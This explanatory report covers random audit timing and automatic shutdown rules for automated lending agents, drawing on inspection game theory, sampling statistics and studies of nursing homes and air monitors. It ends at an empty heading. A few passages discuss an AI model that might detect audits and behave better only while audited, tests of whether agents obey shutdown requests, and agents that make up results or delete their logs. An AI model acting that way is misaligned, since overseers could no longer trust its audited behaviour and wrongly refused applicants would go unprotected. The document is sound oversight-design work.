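# Randomly Timed Audits and Automatic Shutdown Rules for Automated Decision Systems

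## How randomly timed audits and automatic shutdown work together

Randomly timed audits and automatic shutdown can be combined to supervise software that makes decisions on its own. An overseer checks a sample of the decisions on dates that the firm running the software cannot predict. After a set number of failed checks, the software stops without anyone having to decide to stop it. Arms-control analysts were already working out how to schedule inspections against a cheating opponent in the early 1960s, and machines and stock exchanges have long had automatic stops. Combining the two for AI systems is newer and has mostly not been put into practice.

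An automated decision agent is software that makes and carries out decisions, such as granting a loan or placing an order, without a person approving each one. The operator is the firm that runs the agent and is responsible for it. The oversight body audits the agent and may be a regulator, an outside auditor or an independent unit inside the firm.

Suppose a lender's agent decides 2,000 loan applications a day, and the lender's oversight body audits the agent every 30 days on average. The agent makes about 60,000 decisions between audits, and no loan officer reads any of them before they take effect.

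### The four parts

An audit checks a sample of the agent's decisions at one point in time against a stated standard, and the agent either passes or fails. At the lender, an auditor might check whether the agent followed the written credit policy in a few hundred files. Because the auditor reads only a sample, a bad agent can pass by chance or a sound one can fail. The second error is a false failure.

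The oversight body can schedule audits at regular intervals and shift each date by a random amount (jitter), or it can draw each interval at random. The average interval can be 30 days with either method, but the operator's chances of guessing the next audit date differ greatly.

Because an audit can produce a false failure, a consecutive-failure rule shuts the agent down only after *k* failed audits in a row. A pass resets the count to zero, so with *k* at three, the sequence fail, fail, pass, fail leaves the lender's count at one. Waiting for repeated failures also delays the shutdown of an agent that really has gone wrong. If a lending agent goes wrong today and fails every audit from now on, its third failure will come after two and a half to three months, on average, and it will have decided at least 150,000 applications by then.

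The last part is the shutdown, which should leave the system in a safe state, meaning that its unfinished business is settled and it does the least harm while stopped. Cutting off the lending agent in the middle of a working day would leave some applicants with half-processed files and others with an approved loan but no money.

### Kinds of stop, and where people stand

A kill switch lets a person or a rule stop an agent's activity at once. A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. The lender might set one to halt the agent on any day when approvals pass $20 million, whatever the last audit showed. A market-wide trading halt is much broader because it stops trading for every participant at once, usually after a steep fall in prices, even though most of them have done nothing wrong.

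The consecutive-failure rule works like a very slow circuit breaker. It triggers the kill switch for one agent at one firm when the number of consecutive failed audits crosses the limit, *k*. The lender also needs the $20 million limit to guard against faults that could ruin it in an afternoon, because the next audit may be weeks away.

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system and can intervene. At five minutes per application, putting someone in the loop for all 2,000 daily applications would take about 167 hours a day, the work of 21 full-time loan officers. The lender presumably bought the agent to avoid employing them. The two approaches can be combined. *Can AI autonomously build, operate, and use the entire data stack?* (2025), a paper on AI agents for data management, calls for strict rules on when an agent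 must request human help in ambiguous or risky cases, alongside mechanisms for deactivating it. At the lender, such rules would put a person in the loop for the few ambiguous or risky applications and on the loop for the rest.

### What each party can hide

The operator knows how the agent behaves on an ordinary day, and the oversight body mostly does not. The operator also knows about settings changes and pressure from the sales side to lend more, and it often controls the records that reach the auditor. The oversight body has less private information, mainly the date of the next audit and which files it will open. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) includes this imbalance in its model. The inspected party can watch the inspector and count the visits, while the inspector learns of a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens.

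Timing exploitation means behaving well when an audit is likely and worse when it is not. For example, an operator can use a settings file to apply strict affordability checks in the last week of the month, when the auditors come, and loose ones in the other three weeks. The AI model inside the agent could also do this if something in its input reveals the audit, and the operator may be as unaware of it as the auditor. Keeping audit dates secret helps defend against the operator, but it does much less against a model that can detect an audit in progress without knowing the date.

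The concern that a model might time its behaviour to audits is hypothetical, with no documented case behind it. Researchers do study whether models can recognise a test. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work, to test whether the agent stops when an authorised person tells it to. The paper also analyses how recognisable these tests are as tests.

An operator can gain from timing its compliance only if the audit mainly reflects the days around it. If the auditor draws files from the whole month, using a log the operator cannot edit, a strict final week will not hide three lax ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside reviews of AI developers, includes a similar caveat that unannounced visits may add little where the thing under review is hard to manipulate in advance.

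### The hazard rate

How well an operator can predict the next audit depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that an audit comes in the next short period, given that none has come since the last one. The three schedules below each audit the lending agent every 30 days on average, and their hazard rates use one day as the short period.

| Schedule | Hazard on day 1 | On day 30, if no audit yet | On day 59, if no audit yet |
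|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30th day | zero | certain | does not arise |
| One day picked evenly from days 1 to 59 | 1 in 59 | 1 in 30 | certain |
| A fresh draw each morning with a 1-in-30 chance | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 |

Under the fixed calendar, the operator has 29 days when it knows no audit will happen. Picking one day at random, with each day equally likely, is better, but the daily risk of an audit starts below 2 percent and climbs, so an operator that wants to cheat will do it early and clean up afterward. Under the daily draw, the time since the last audit doesn't help the operator predict the next one. However, the audits would be irregularly spaced, with about 13 percent of the gaps running past 60 days.

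### The inspection game

The theory behind this comes from arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, models an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban. The other side may tamper with the population being sampled. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) lets the inspector announce the odds of an inspection in advance. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the subject as a special area of game theory with uses in many fields where inspection is mandatory.

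The simplest inspection game has two players with two choices each. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses Munich's public transport as an example. A passenger either pays the fare *f* or dodges it. The transport company either checks the passenger's ticket, at a cost of *e*, or doesn't. A passenger caught without a ticket pays a fine *b*, which is larger than *e*.

| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
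|---|---|---|
| Company checks | company *f* − *e*, passenger −*f* | company *b* − *e*, passenger −*b* |
| Company does not check | company *f*, passenger −*f* | company 0, passenger 0 |

None of the four cells is stable. If the company always checks, the passenger pays and each check wastes *e*. If the company then stops checking, the passenger dodges and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise. The company should check with a probability *p* that makes the average cost of dodging, *pb*, equal to the fare, *f*, so *p* = *f*/*b*. The passenger pays with probability 1 − *e*/*b*, so that fines just cover the cost of the checks on average.

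Suppose careful lending costs the lender $1,000 a day in business it turns away, and a failed audit costs it $30,000. If the auditor comes every 30th day, the lender can be careful on that day and careless on the other 29, gaining $29,000 a cycle without ever paying a penalty. If the auditor instead makes a secret draw each morning, with a 1-in-30 chance of an audit, a careless day still saves $1,000 but also adds an average of $1,000 in penalties. The lender no longer gains by being careless, and the oversight body does no more audits on average than before. With any penalty above $30,000, careful lending is cheaper.

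That calculation assumes that the operator always fails an audit on a careless day and that the audit reveals nothing about earlier days, but it does show how the audits and the shutdown rule depend on each other. The audits determine *p*, and the shutdown accounts for most of *b*, since a month without lending would cost the firm far more than most fines. But if the shutdown comes only after three failures, the first failure is much less of a deterrent. Even with no idea when the next audit will come, an operator can risk some carelessness while its count is clean, then turn careful after two failures until a pass resets the count.

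Real inspections are also less random than those in the model. According to Avenhaus, the Munich figures came close to *p* = *f*/*b*, but fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, probably in part because habitual dodgers recognised them in time.

Announcing the odds of an inspection helps the inspector, as long as the dates stay secret. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can commit to a random schedule gets lawful behaviour until the inspections run out. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, retells Dresher's problem with a smuggler who knows how many inspections customs can make and learns of each one as it happens. After the last one, he can smuggle without being caught. A quota also makes the hazard rate change over time. With one inspection left for three periods, and a penalty equal to the gain from one violation, von Stengel's formula has the inspector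 inspect with probability 1/4 in the first period. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/3 in the second period and to 1 in the third. If an oversight body promises a lender exactly twelve audits a year and the twelfth comes early, the lender can break the rules for the rest of the year without being audited.

Randomly timed audits do very little if the firm knows the schedule. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a firm that reported on itself over twelve rounds, four of which an auditor chose at random to check. The firm reported honestly in the four rounds it expected to be audited and overstated its figure by five percentage points in the rest. When the firm knew which rounds the auditor had chosen, the auditor never caught it. When the firm had to guess, the auditor caught it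 in all 30 runs, after 2.1 rounds on average. The data are synthetic and the simulated firm has nothing to win or lose, so the result concerns the logic of audit schedules and doesn't show how real firms behave. The simulation also has no shutdown rule.

### Whether anyone uses the full combination

A brief search in October 2026 found no regulator or firm that combines unpredictable audits of an automated decision agent with a failure count and automatic shutdown. The search could easily have missed an example, because it consisted of three queries, one on the web and two among research preprints, and did not cover news archives or regulators' own sites.

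Proposals for overseeing AI developers include some parts of a system that combines random audits with automatic shutdown. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether a developer's staff still understand the research that AI systems produce for them, with some of the audits chosen at random. If 25 percent of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits every three months give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. A failure would lead to closer scrutiny, not automatic shutdown, and people would decide what to do next.

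*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes unannounced reviews as valuable because they show how a developer operates under normal conditions, but it also lists practical difficulties, including vetting the reviewers, freeing staff at short notice and possibly pausing a large training run. Developers may refuse such reviews if they have the choice. An auditor of the lending agent would avoid most of these difficulties, because the auditor needs only a copy of the log and doesn't have to schedule time with staff. For physical sites, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts periodic or surprise inspection of data centres as feasible now. But it also describes a four-level scheme for AI auditing by Brundage and colleagues, who put short-notice inspections in the top level, together with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, and judge the highest levels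 not yet feasible.

The closest real precedent is a rule under which the US Department of Agriculture began testing ground beef for *Salmonella* in the 1990s. Regulatory Essentials Specialists' *Salmonella testing; Pathogen Reduction Standards* reproduces the rule, which had three steps. After one failed series of tests, a plant had to act immediately to meet the standard. After a second consecutive failure, it had to reassess its safety plan. After a third, the department suspended inspection, which in effect closes a plant. The suspension lasted until the plant gave satisfactory written assurances of what it had corrected, according to the case report *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. U.S. Dept. of Agriculture*. This is a consecutive-failure rule with *k* set to three and a condition for restarting, though whether the tests were unannounced is a separate question.

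Supreme Beef, a Texas processor, challenged the rule in court, and in December 2001 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the department had no authority to close a plant for failing these tests. *Salmonella*, unlike a deadlier strain of *E. coli*, did not count as an adulterant, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Appeals Court Says USDA Exceeded Its Authority With Food Safety Tests* (2001). A lender whose agent had failed three audits without breaking any law could raise the same objection to a regulator's shutdown rule.

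## Deciding what an audit checks and what counts as a failure

The lender's oversight body needs a clear definition of an error to answer an objection like Supreme Beef's. It has to choose which decisions to examine, what to compare them with, which records to demand and how many errors make a failure. It should write these choices down before the first audit, because an operator facing a shutdown will dispute them.

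### Which decisions to open

The simplest method is to sample at random. The auditor picks 300 of the roughly 60,000 decisions made since the last audit, giving each the same chance of being chosen. The error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate across all the decisions.

US bank examiners, by contrast, look for discrimination by comparing refusals of applicants from a legally protected group with approvals of other applicants. FDIC's *Fair Lending* (2025), an appendix to the examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, describes the method. If more than 150 protected-group applicants were refused, examiners read between 75 and 150 of their files. They choose the files by judgement and look for marginal cases, such as an applicant who narrowly missed the requirement that the lender gave as its reason for refusal. In one of the manual's examples,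 an applicant's debts take up 50 percent of income against a guideline of 36 percent. The applicant seems far from qualifying, but only because that figure leaves out part-time earnings described in the application.

Marginal files are a good place to look for unfair treatment, since a clearly qualified applicant probably gets the loan even if the system is unfair. But the error rate in marginal files is a poor guide to the overall rate, because eleven errors in 300 hard cases might be excellent work. The lender's auditor therefore needs a random sample for the pass/fail test and a separate, hand-picked sample to find problems that the random one would miss.

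A random sample of all decisions can still hide a high error rate among refusals. Suppose the agent refuses 30 percent of applicants, one refusal in 20 is wrong, and it makes no other mistakes. Its error rate over all decisions is 1.5 percent, so it would pass the test described below more than 99 times in 100 while wrongly refusing 900 people a month. Sampling refusals and approvals separately, with an error limit for each, fixes this.

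### What to compare them with

The lender's written credit policy is the easiest standard to apply. Two auditors should agree, for example, on whether the agent verified the applicant's income. However, the operator writes the policy, and an agent that follows a bad policy would still pass the audit.

A second standard comes from the law. FDIC examiners check whether the facts a lender relied on at the time support the reason it gave for a refusal. If the agent marks an applicant down for a short employment history but the letter cites insufficient income, the audit should count an error even if the refusal was right, because the applicant will try to fix the wrong problem. An agent built on a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, so the auditor should check the letter against the recorded score, however sensible the letter sounds.

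Deciding when a gap between groups counts as a failure is harder, partly because the law has just changed. A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy hits one group harder than another, from Regulation B, the main US regulation on credit discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not agree with the change. KPMG notes that the prohibitions on disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant worse because of group membership, remain in place. An internal audit unit can still limit the gap as the firm's own standard, but a regulator that tried to shut an agent down over the gap alone would be open to the Supreme Beef objection.

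An auditor also cannot find a gap in approval rates between groups by looking at a single file. With 150 applicants from each of two groups and approval rates near 60 percent, chance alone can produce a gap of 11 percentage points in either direction. Across the full log of 60,000 decisions, split evenly between the groups, that margin falls to less than one point. The auditor should therefore measure gaps on the whole log. Because the groups may differ in income or debt, the auditor should then compare similar applicants.

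In a second assessment, for matters of judgement, an experienced underwriter decides the same application without seeing the agent's answer. Disagreement doesn't prove an error. FDIC examiners accept opposite decisions on applicants with different strengths and weaknesses, where underwriters could reasonably disagree, but not on identical applicants. The lender can have a third reader settle disputed files.

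Repayment data arrive too late to serve as the test in a monthly audit. A loan that the agent approves today may take a year to go bad, and by then a dozen audits have passed. The data also don't show wrong refusals, because a refused applicant never borrows from the lender. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists missing and delayed correct answers among the main barriers to checking AI systems in use. Repayment data can still help the lender revise its policy every year or so.

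In the worked example, a file counts as an error if the agent broke the credit policy, gave the applicant a wrong reason, or refused credit to someone who two reviewers agree should have been approved.

### What the auditor needs to see

The auditor has to reconstruct each decision as the agent made it. This requires the application, the credit report the agent received, the model version and settings in force, the score, the letter and any later change by an employee. A new credit report is not a substitute, because the applicant's debts may have changed since the decision. For credit-scoring systems, FDIC examiners also request every cutoff score the lender used during the period, with the reason for each change. With that history, an auditor would catch the operator described earlier, who loosens the affordability checks for three weeks of every month.

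The log must also be complete, because otherwise an operator could hide failures by leaving those files out. The auditor could check approved loans against bank payment records, which show every loan paid out. Refusals involve no payment, so the auditor could check them against the serial numbers that the lender's website assigns to new applications.

Many operators may not have these records, even if the law requires them. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, finds that current agent-building software does not consistently generate the records needed to monitor agents. Recording everything isn't practical either. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank whose agents handle new clients. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning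 step and tool use would cost too much, and the record would be split among several firms that don't share data. The file an auditor needs for one loan is much smaller than a record of everything the agents do.

The purpose of an audit determines whether the auditor needs access to the model itself. Rao and colleagues report a growing view that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals. They also describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. An auditor who checks loans against a credit policy can count errors without seeing the model's internals or training data, but may struggle to explain them. A lender that rents its model from a developer may be unable to offer such access.

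Rerunning old applications is a cheaper way to learn about the agent. AI agents can give different answers to the same request, so a mismatch with the log doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the log. But the lender should want to know if the agent approves an application in 12 of 20 reruns and refuses it in the other eight, because the real applicant's result then depended largely on chance.

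### Turning 300 files into a pass or a fail

Suppose the oversight body tolerates an error rate of 2 percent. An agent with exactly that rate will average six errors per 300 files, but some samples will contain more by chance. If seven errors were enough to fail, the agent would fail 39 percent of its audits despite meeting the standard. So the limit has to be higher, and in this example an agent fails if the audit finds 11 or more errors.

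NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page of its statistics handbook, gives the formula for the chance of passing. With a true error rate *p*, the chance of failing is one minus that:

P(fail) = 1 − Σ C(300, *d*) × *p*ᵈ × (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁻ᵈ, summed over *d* = 0 to 10

Here *d* is the number of errors in the sample, and C(300, *d*) is the number of ways to pick *d* files out of 300. At a true error rate of 2 percent, the false-failure rate is 4.1 percent. At a true error rate of 4 percent, twice the tolerated rate, the agent fails 65.7 percent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger sample, each with the limit that brings the false-failure rate closest to 4 percent.

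| Files read | Errors that fail the audit | Chance of failing at a true rate of 2% | Chance of failing at a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 or more | 5.1% | 37.1% |
| 300 | 11 or more | 4.1% | 65.7% |
| 1,000 | 29 or more | 3.3% | 97.3% |

An agent that makes twice the tolerated number of errors will usually pass an audit of 100 files and almost never pass one of 1,000. But at half an hour per file, checking 1,000 files takes 500 hours, while checking 300 takes 150. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the auditor can use 300 files to estimate the error rate about as precisely for 600,000 decisions as for 60,000.

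The limit matters as much as the sample size. If the oversight body kept the same proportion, 11 errors in 300 files or about 3.7 percent, and failed the agent at 37 errors in 1,000, false failures would almost disappear (0.04 percent), but it would catch an agent with a 4 percent error rate only 71 percent of the time. Reading the extra files would mostly protect the operator from false failures.

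Factories have long used this kind of test, and the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives their customary risks as a 5 percent chance of rejecting a good batch and a 10 percent chance of accepting a bad one. The 300-file audit meets the first standard but passes an agent with a 4 percent error rate about a third of the time, and each of those passes resets the count under a consecutive-failure rule. The audit has a 90 percent chance of catching an agent only when the agent's true error rate is about 5.1 percent or higher. To meet both standards, with a 2 percent error rate treated as good and 4 percent as bad, the auditor would have to read around 600 files.

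These figures assume that the auditor never misjudges a file. If the auditor wrongly marks one sound file in 100 as an error, an agent with a 2 percent error rate will appear to have a rate of almost 3 percent, and its false-failure rate will rise from 4 percent to more than 28 percent. This is a good reason to have a second person read every file that the first marks as an error, especially when the standard involves judgement. Using several tests also raises the false-failure rate. If an audit has three independent tests, each with a 4.1 percent false-failure rate, and failing any one fails the audit, a sound agent has nearly a 12 percent chance of failing.

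The operator can also protect itself by keeping the agent's error rate well below the limit. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent fails the 300-file audit less than once in 1,000 attempts.

### Critical failures

A limit on the number of errors works when the lender can tolerate a few of them. Some failures are critical, such as an agent deleting its own log or paying out more than its authority allows. One confirmed critical failure should stop the agent at once, whatever its record in earlier audits.

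Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) offers a starting point for deciding which failures are critical. It ranks agents by the stakes of their actions, how reversible those actions are and how much freedom the agent has in using tools and memory. But it classes work in a regulated high-risk field as high-stakes and financial transactions as irreversible, which covers nearly everything a lending agent does. The lender needs a shorter list of specific events that can be proved from the records, because people will dispute a stop that depends on one reviewer's idea of fairness.

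Random samples often miss rare events. If one decision in 1,000 is a critical failure, the agent makes about 60 such failures a month, but a sample of 300 decisions has only a 26 percent chance of including one. The auditor should therefore search the whole log by computer for payouts above the agent's limit, payments with no matching approval and missing serial numbers. A second person should check any hit against the original records the same day, because a mistaken finding would shut down a sound agent and no later audit would correct the error.

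### Whether live monitoring makes audits unnecessary

An operator could reasonably object that software can watch every decision as it happens, while an audit reads only 300 files a month. In its report, the Partnership on AI argues for automated monitors that track an agent's behaviour, flag anything unusual, and either halt the agent or call a person. The case for them is strongest where actions are hard to undo, and for sudden faults live monitoring is clearly better than an audit. Suppose a bad update pushes the lending agent's error rate to 20 percent for three days before someone fixes it. The agent makes 1,200 wrong decisions in that time, but its error rate for the month is only 3.8 percent, and it would pass the 300-file audit about 40 percent of the time. A monitor that tracks the daily refusal rate might catch the fault on the first morning.

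Monitors also miss many failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested lightweight monitors that learn what healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when an agent departs from them. Across 2,823 recorded runs, the best one caught 71 percent of failures with false alarms limited to 5 percent. The failures included agents that repeated themselves in loops or made up results, which are quite different from wrongly refusing a loan. If the same rates held for the lender, with 40 errors among 2,000 daily decisions, the monitor would catch about 28 of them and raise about 98 false alarms. Someone would have to review all 126 flagged decisions, and Srikumar and Nguyen point out that this takes expertise, because the reviewer must tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one.

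A wrong decision can also look normal. If the agent has wrongly refused a certain kind of applicant since its first day, a monitor trained on the agent's past runs will treat those refusals as normal. Slow drift is hard to detect for a similar reason. The lack of known correct answers is also a bigger problem for monitors than for auditors, because a monitor has seconds to judge a file and an auditor has half an hour.

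The bigger weakness is that the operator usually owns the monitor, decides what it measures, sets its alarm threshold and receives the alarms. At a workshop for the study by Rao and colleagues, one participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. The study draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers, so it is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Its open questions include how monitoring relates to auditing and how often to monitor.

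An auditor can still use the operator's monitoring after testing it. FDIC examiners do something similar with a lender's own fair-lending review. They recheck 10 percent of the files it covered, up to 50 per group, and if the data and methods are sound, they can skip work the lender has already done. The lending agent's auditor could also check whether each error in the 300-file sample set off an alarm at the time. If the sample contains 11 errors and the monitor flagged two, the lender's daily reports have probably been missing most of the agent's mistakes.

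## What happens when audits can be predicted

Inspectors usually measure a firm only when they visit it, so few researchers know how firms behave the rest of the time. The exceptions include US nursing homes, which report their staffing for every day of the year, and US air pollution, which satellites measure whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. A field trial in Chilean fish markets and a computer simulation add evidence on what changes when firms can't predict when inspectors will come.

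### Unannounced but predictable

State inspectors visit each US nursing home without warning, at least once every 15 months and about once a year on average. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) shows that homes can still predict roughly when inspectors will come. The weekly chance of an inspection stays close to zero for about 35 weeks after the last one, so managers can relax during that time. The chance then climbs steeply, and 74 percent of inspections come between weeks 40 and 60.

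An audit is unannounced if the operator gets no notice of the date, but it is unpredictable only if the time since the last audit doesn't help the operator guess when the next one will come. If a lender's auditor always arrives without notice on the first Tuesday of the month, the audits are unannounced but perfectly predictable. Many inspection programmes are predictable to a lesser degree. Gandhi and colleagues found that for New York restaurants, mines, public housing and several kinds of manufacturer, the time since the last inspection is a good guide to whether the next one is near.

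The nursing homes appear to respond to the general risk of inspection, which any manager can work out from the calendar, rather than to tip-offs. Staffing doesn't rise in the days before inspectors arrive, and an inspection that comes ten weeks sooner finds about 0.1 more violations on average.

### Effort and survival follow the risk

To track effort between inspections, Gandhi and colleagues combined nine measures into one index. Most of the measures are staffing hours from payroll records for 2017 to 2019. They compared each home's effort with its own baseline in weeks 21 to 30 after an inspection, when another is unlikely. Effort is somewhat above this baseline in the first 20 weeks, when inspectors may return to check that the home has fixed its violations. It then levels off and rises again as the next inspection approaches.

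Patient survival follows the same pattern. When effort is one standard deviation higher, mortality is 5.4 percent lower. But the paper's charts show effort rising by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation before an inspection, so the effect on mortality over the cycle is less than 1 percent. The effect is concentrated in for-profit homes and among patients in their first three months, many of whom are recovering from a hospital stay.

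The study is observational, so something other than inspections could affect both effort and survival. Patients' predicted survival, calculated from their condition before admission, hardly changes over the inspection cycle, so the pattern is unlikely to be explained by homes admitting sicker patients when inspections are unlikely. Homes also raise their effort sooner in states where inspections are closer together, as expected if they are responding to the risk of inspection. In states where the gaps between inspections vary more, homes let their effort fall more slowly after a visit, which is the closest the data come to showing the effect of irregular timing directly.

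### What unpredictable inspections might save

To estimate the effect of fully unpredictable inspections, Gandhi and colleagues built a model in which each home weighs the weekly cost of effort against a better result if the inspectors come. The result depends on accumulated effort, *S*, which the model updates each week from that week's effort, *E*:

*S*(this week) = 0.75 × *E*(this week) + 0.25 × *S*(last week)

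Under the estimated weights, the current week and the one before make up about 94 percent of what counts at an inspection, so a home has a strong reason to save its effort for weeks when an inspection is likely.

The table shows the simulated results. Lives saved are per year, compared with no inspections. Information is the share of the regulator's uncertainty about a home's current quality that inspections remove in an average week.

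| Simulated schedule | Lives saved | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same number of inspections, equal risk every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Same number of inspections, fixed date | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current timing, 25 percent more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |

In the simulation, making inspections unpredictable saves 10 percent more lives, about as many as inspecting 10 percent more often would. The regulator loses 2.7 percent of its information, because some homes go a long time without an inspection. According to the paper, regulators already struggle to carry out the inspections the law requires, which makes an improvement that needs no extra visits attractive.

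The 10 percent figure is rough, however. Gandhi and colleagues give a range of 88 to 96 extra lives, but that range covers only the uncertainty in the model's estimated parameters and assumes the model itself is right. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025), put the gain at 12.2 percent, or about 104 lives, which is outside that range. In both versions, unpredictable timing helps and the loss of information is small.

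### What happens once the inspectors arrive

Nursing home staffing jumps on the day an inspection starts and stays high for about four days, and the average inspection lasts nearly five. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, find strong responses like this in several core areas of care, and nearly all these responses disappear as soon as the inspection ends. Randomizing inspection dates can't prevent this, because homes react after the inspectors arrive.

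The ratings are still useful because patients who enter a higher-rated home are less likely to die. Inspections therefore rank homes correctly, even though they probably overstate how good the care normally is. The ranking holds as long as all the homes improve by a similar amount for inspections. A pass mark is less reliable because it depends on the absolute score. Suppose the lending agent has a true error rate of 4 percent and the operator can cut it to 2 percent on the decisions the auditor samples. The agent would then pass about 96 percent of its 300-file audits, and a shutdown rule that counts failures would almost never trigger.

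### Air monitors on a public calendar

Some US monitors for fine particles run only one day in three, six or twelve, because a technician has to collect the filter after each reading. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published the schedule of monitoring days on its website every year since at least 2001. If readings show that an area exceeds the federal limit, local industry may face expensive emission controls, so a polluter has a reason to run its dirtiest processes on days when the monitor is off.

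Eric Zou tested this in *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) by comparing satellite measurements around the monitors on days they were on and days they were off, from 2001 to 2013. The EPA Office of Inspector General summarises his results in *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). Particle pollution around monitors that ran one day in six was 1.6 percent higher on the off days. The gap was more than 7 percent in counties close to the federal limit and almost zero in counties where the air had recently been good. It disappeared when an agency permanently removed a monitor.

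An average of 1.6 percent is small, and Zou couldn't observe individual plants changing their behaviour. But weather doesn't follow a six-day calendar, and the monitoring days rotate through the week, so neither weather nor weekday traffic can explain the pattern. Zou concludes that the incentive to avoid monitoring is the only plausible explanation.

The Inspector General's staff ran their own analysis of 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020 and found that pollution was about 9 percent higher on off days around monitors that ran one day in three. Their result for monitors that ran one day in six was inconclusive. Zou, by contrast, had found a gap at the one-in-six monitors but none overall at the one-in-three monitors. He did find a gap at one-in-three monitors with no daily monitor nearby.

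The newer analysis also found a gap of about 4 percent at monitors that are supposed to run every day. A public calendar can't explain this gap, because these monitors have no scheduled days off. Local agencies may be switching some of them off when they expect bad air. In 2022 the EPA's air quality office found that 79 of 1,343 particle monitoring sites were offline more often on high-pollution days. Equipment could also fail more often in heavy smoke. The pollution estimates combined satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so they were not fully independent of the network they were used to check. The Inspector General does not claim to have found malicious behaviour at any particular site.

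Still, a site-by-site check found worse air on off days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (36 percent), but at only 22 of 609 daily sites (4 percent). Of the sites with worse air on off days, 18 percent met the federal limit but would have broken it if the gap had counted.

The EPA accepted two recommendations from the report. It has restricted the calendar to monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and it plans to screen sites regularly using other pollution data. The restriction may not achieve much, because the local agencies that might want to hide bad air still receive the calendar, and a plant manager can work out a six-day cycle after seeing a technician collect the filter a few times.

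Monitors that run continuously have no off days to exploit, and they are cheaper, costing about $22,000 a year compared with $41,000 for a monitor with filters. By 2023, only a fifth of the particle sites still ran intermittently. But operators can also game continuous monitors if they can see the readings. In 2017, Texas regulators gave a company data at five-minute intervals, and a press report alleged that the company used it to change its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave one of the same company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after a complaint. A lender that can see its auditor's monitoring dashboard would have the same opportunity.

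### Finding exploitation in independent data

Zou's method would work for many kinds of audit, as long as there is a measurement that the operator doesn't control and that covers both audited and unaudited days. The auditor compares the measurements from the two sets of days, then checks whether the gap is larger when the operator has more to lose and whether it disappears when the audits stop.

For the lending agent, the auditor could use records from outside the firm. A credit bureau records each request for an applicant's credit report, and the lender's bank records each payout. If the lender requests a report for every applicant, the auditor can use these records to make a rough estimate of each day's approval rate, even if the operator has edited its own log.

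Suppose the auditor suspects that the operator tightens its checks in the last week of each month. That week contains about 14,000 decisions and the rest of the month about 46,000. With an approval rate near 70 percent, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.9 percentage points between the two periods. A three-point drop in the last week is unlikely to be chance, but it might have an innocent cause, such as weaker applicants applying just before payday. The auditor should compare similar applicants from both periods before accusing the operator.

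Random audit dates make it much easier to test whether the agent behaves differently before an audit. If the dates are secret, the week before an audit should look like any other week, and effects such as paydays will average out over a dozen audits. If the agent is consistently stricter in the week before an audit, somebody has probably leaked the dates.

The auditor can also look for the equivalent of Zou's counties near the limit. If *k* is three, the operator has the most to lose when the count is two, so the auditor can check whether the agent becomes stricter after its second failure and looser again after its next pass. A change in the approval rate doesn't prove that the agent broke the credit policy, but the auditor can use it to choose which files to open next.

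Auditors can also get independent data by sending in fake customers. Chile bans the sale of hake every September while the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) hired mystery shoppers who tried to buy hake from market stalls during the ban. Many sellers had hidden the fish from government inspectors but still sold it to the shoppers. An auditor could similarly send the lending agent test applications with known correct answers, provided the agent can't tell them from real ones.

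### When more audits make things worse

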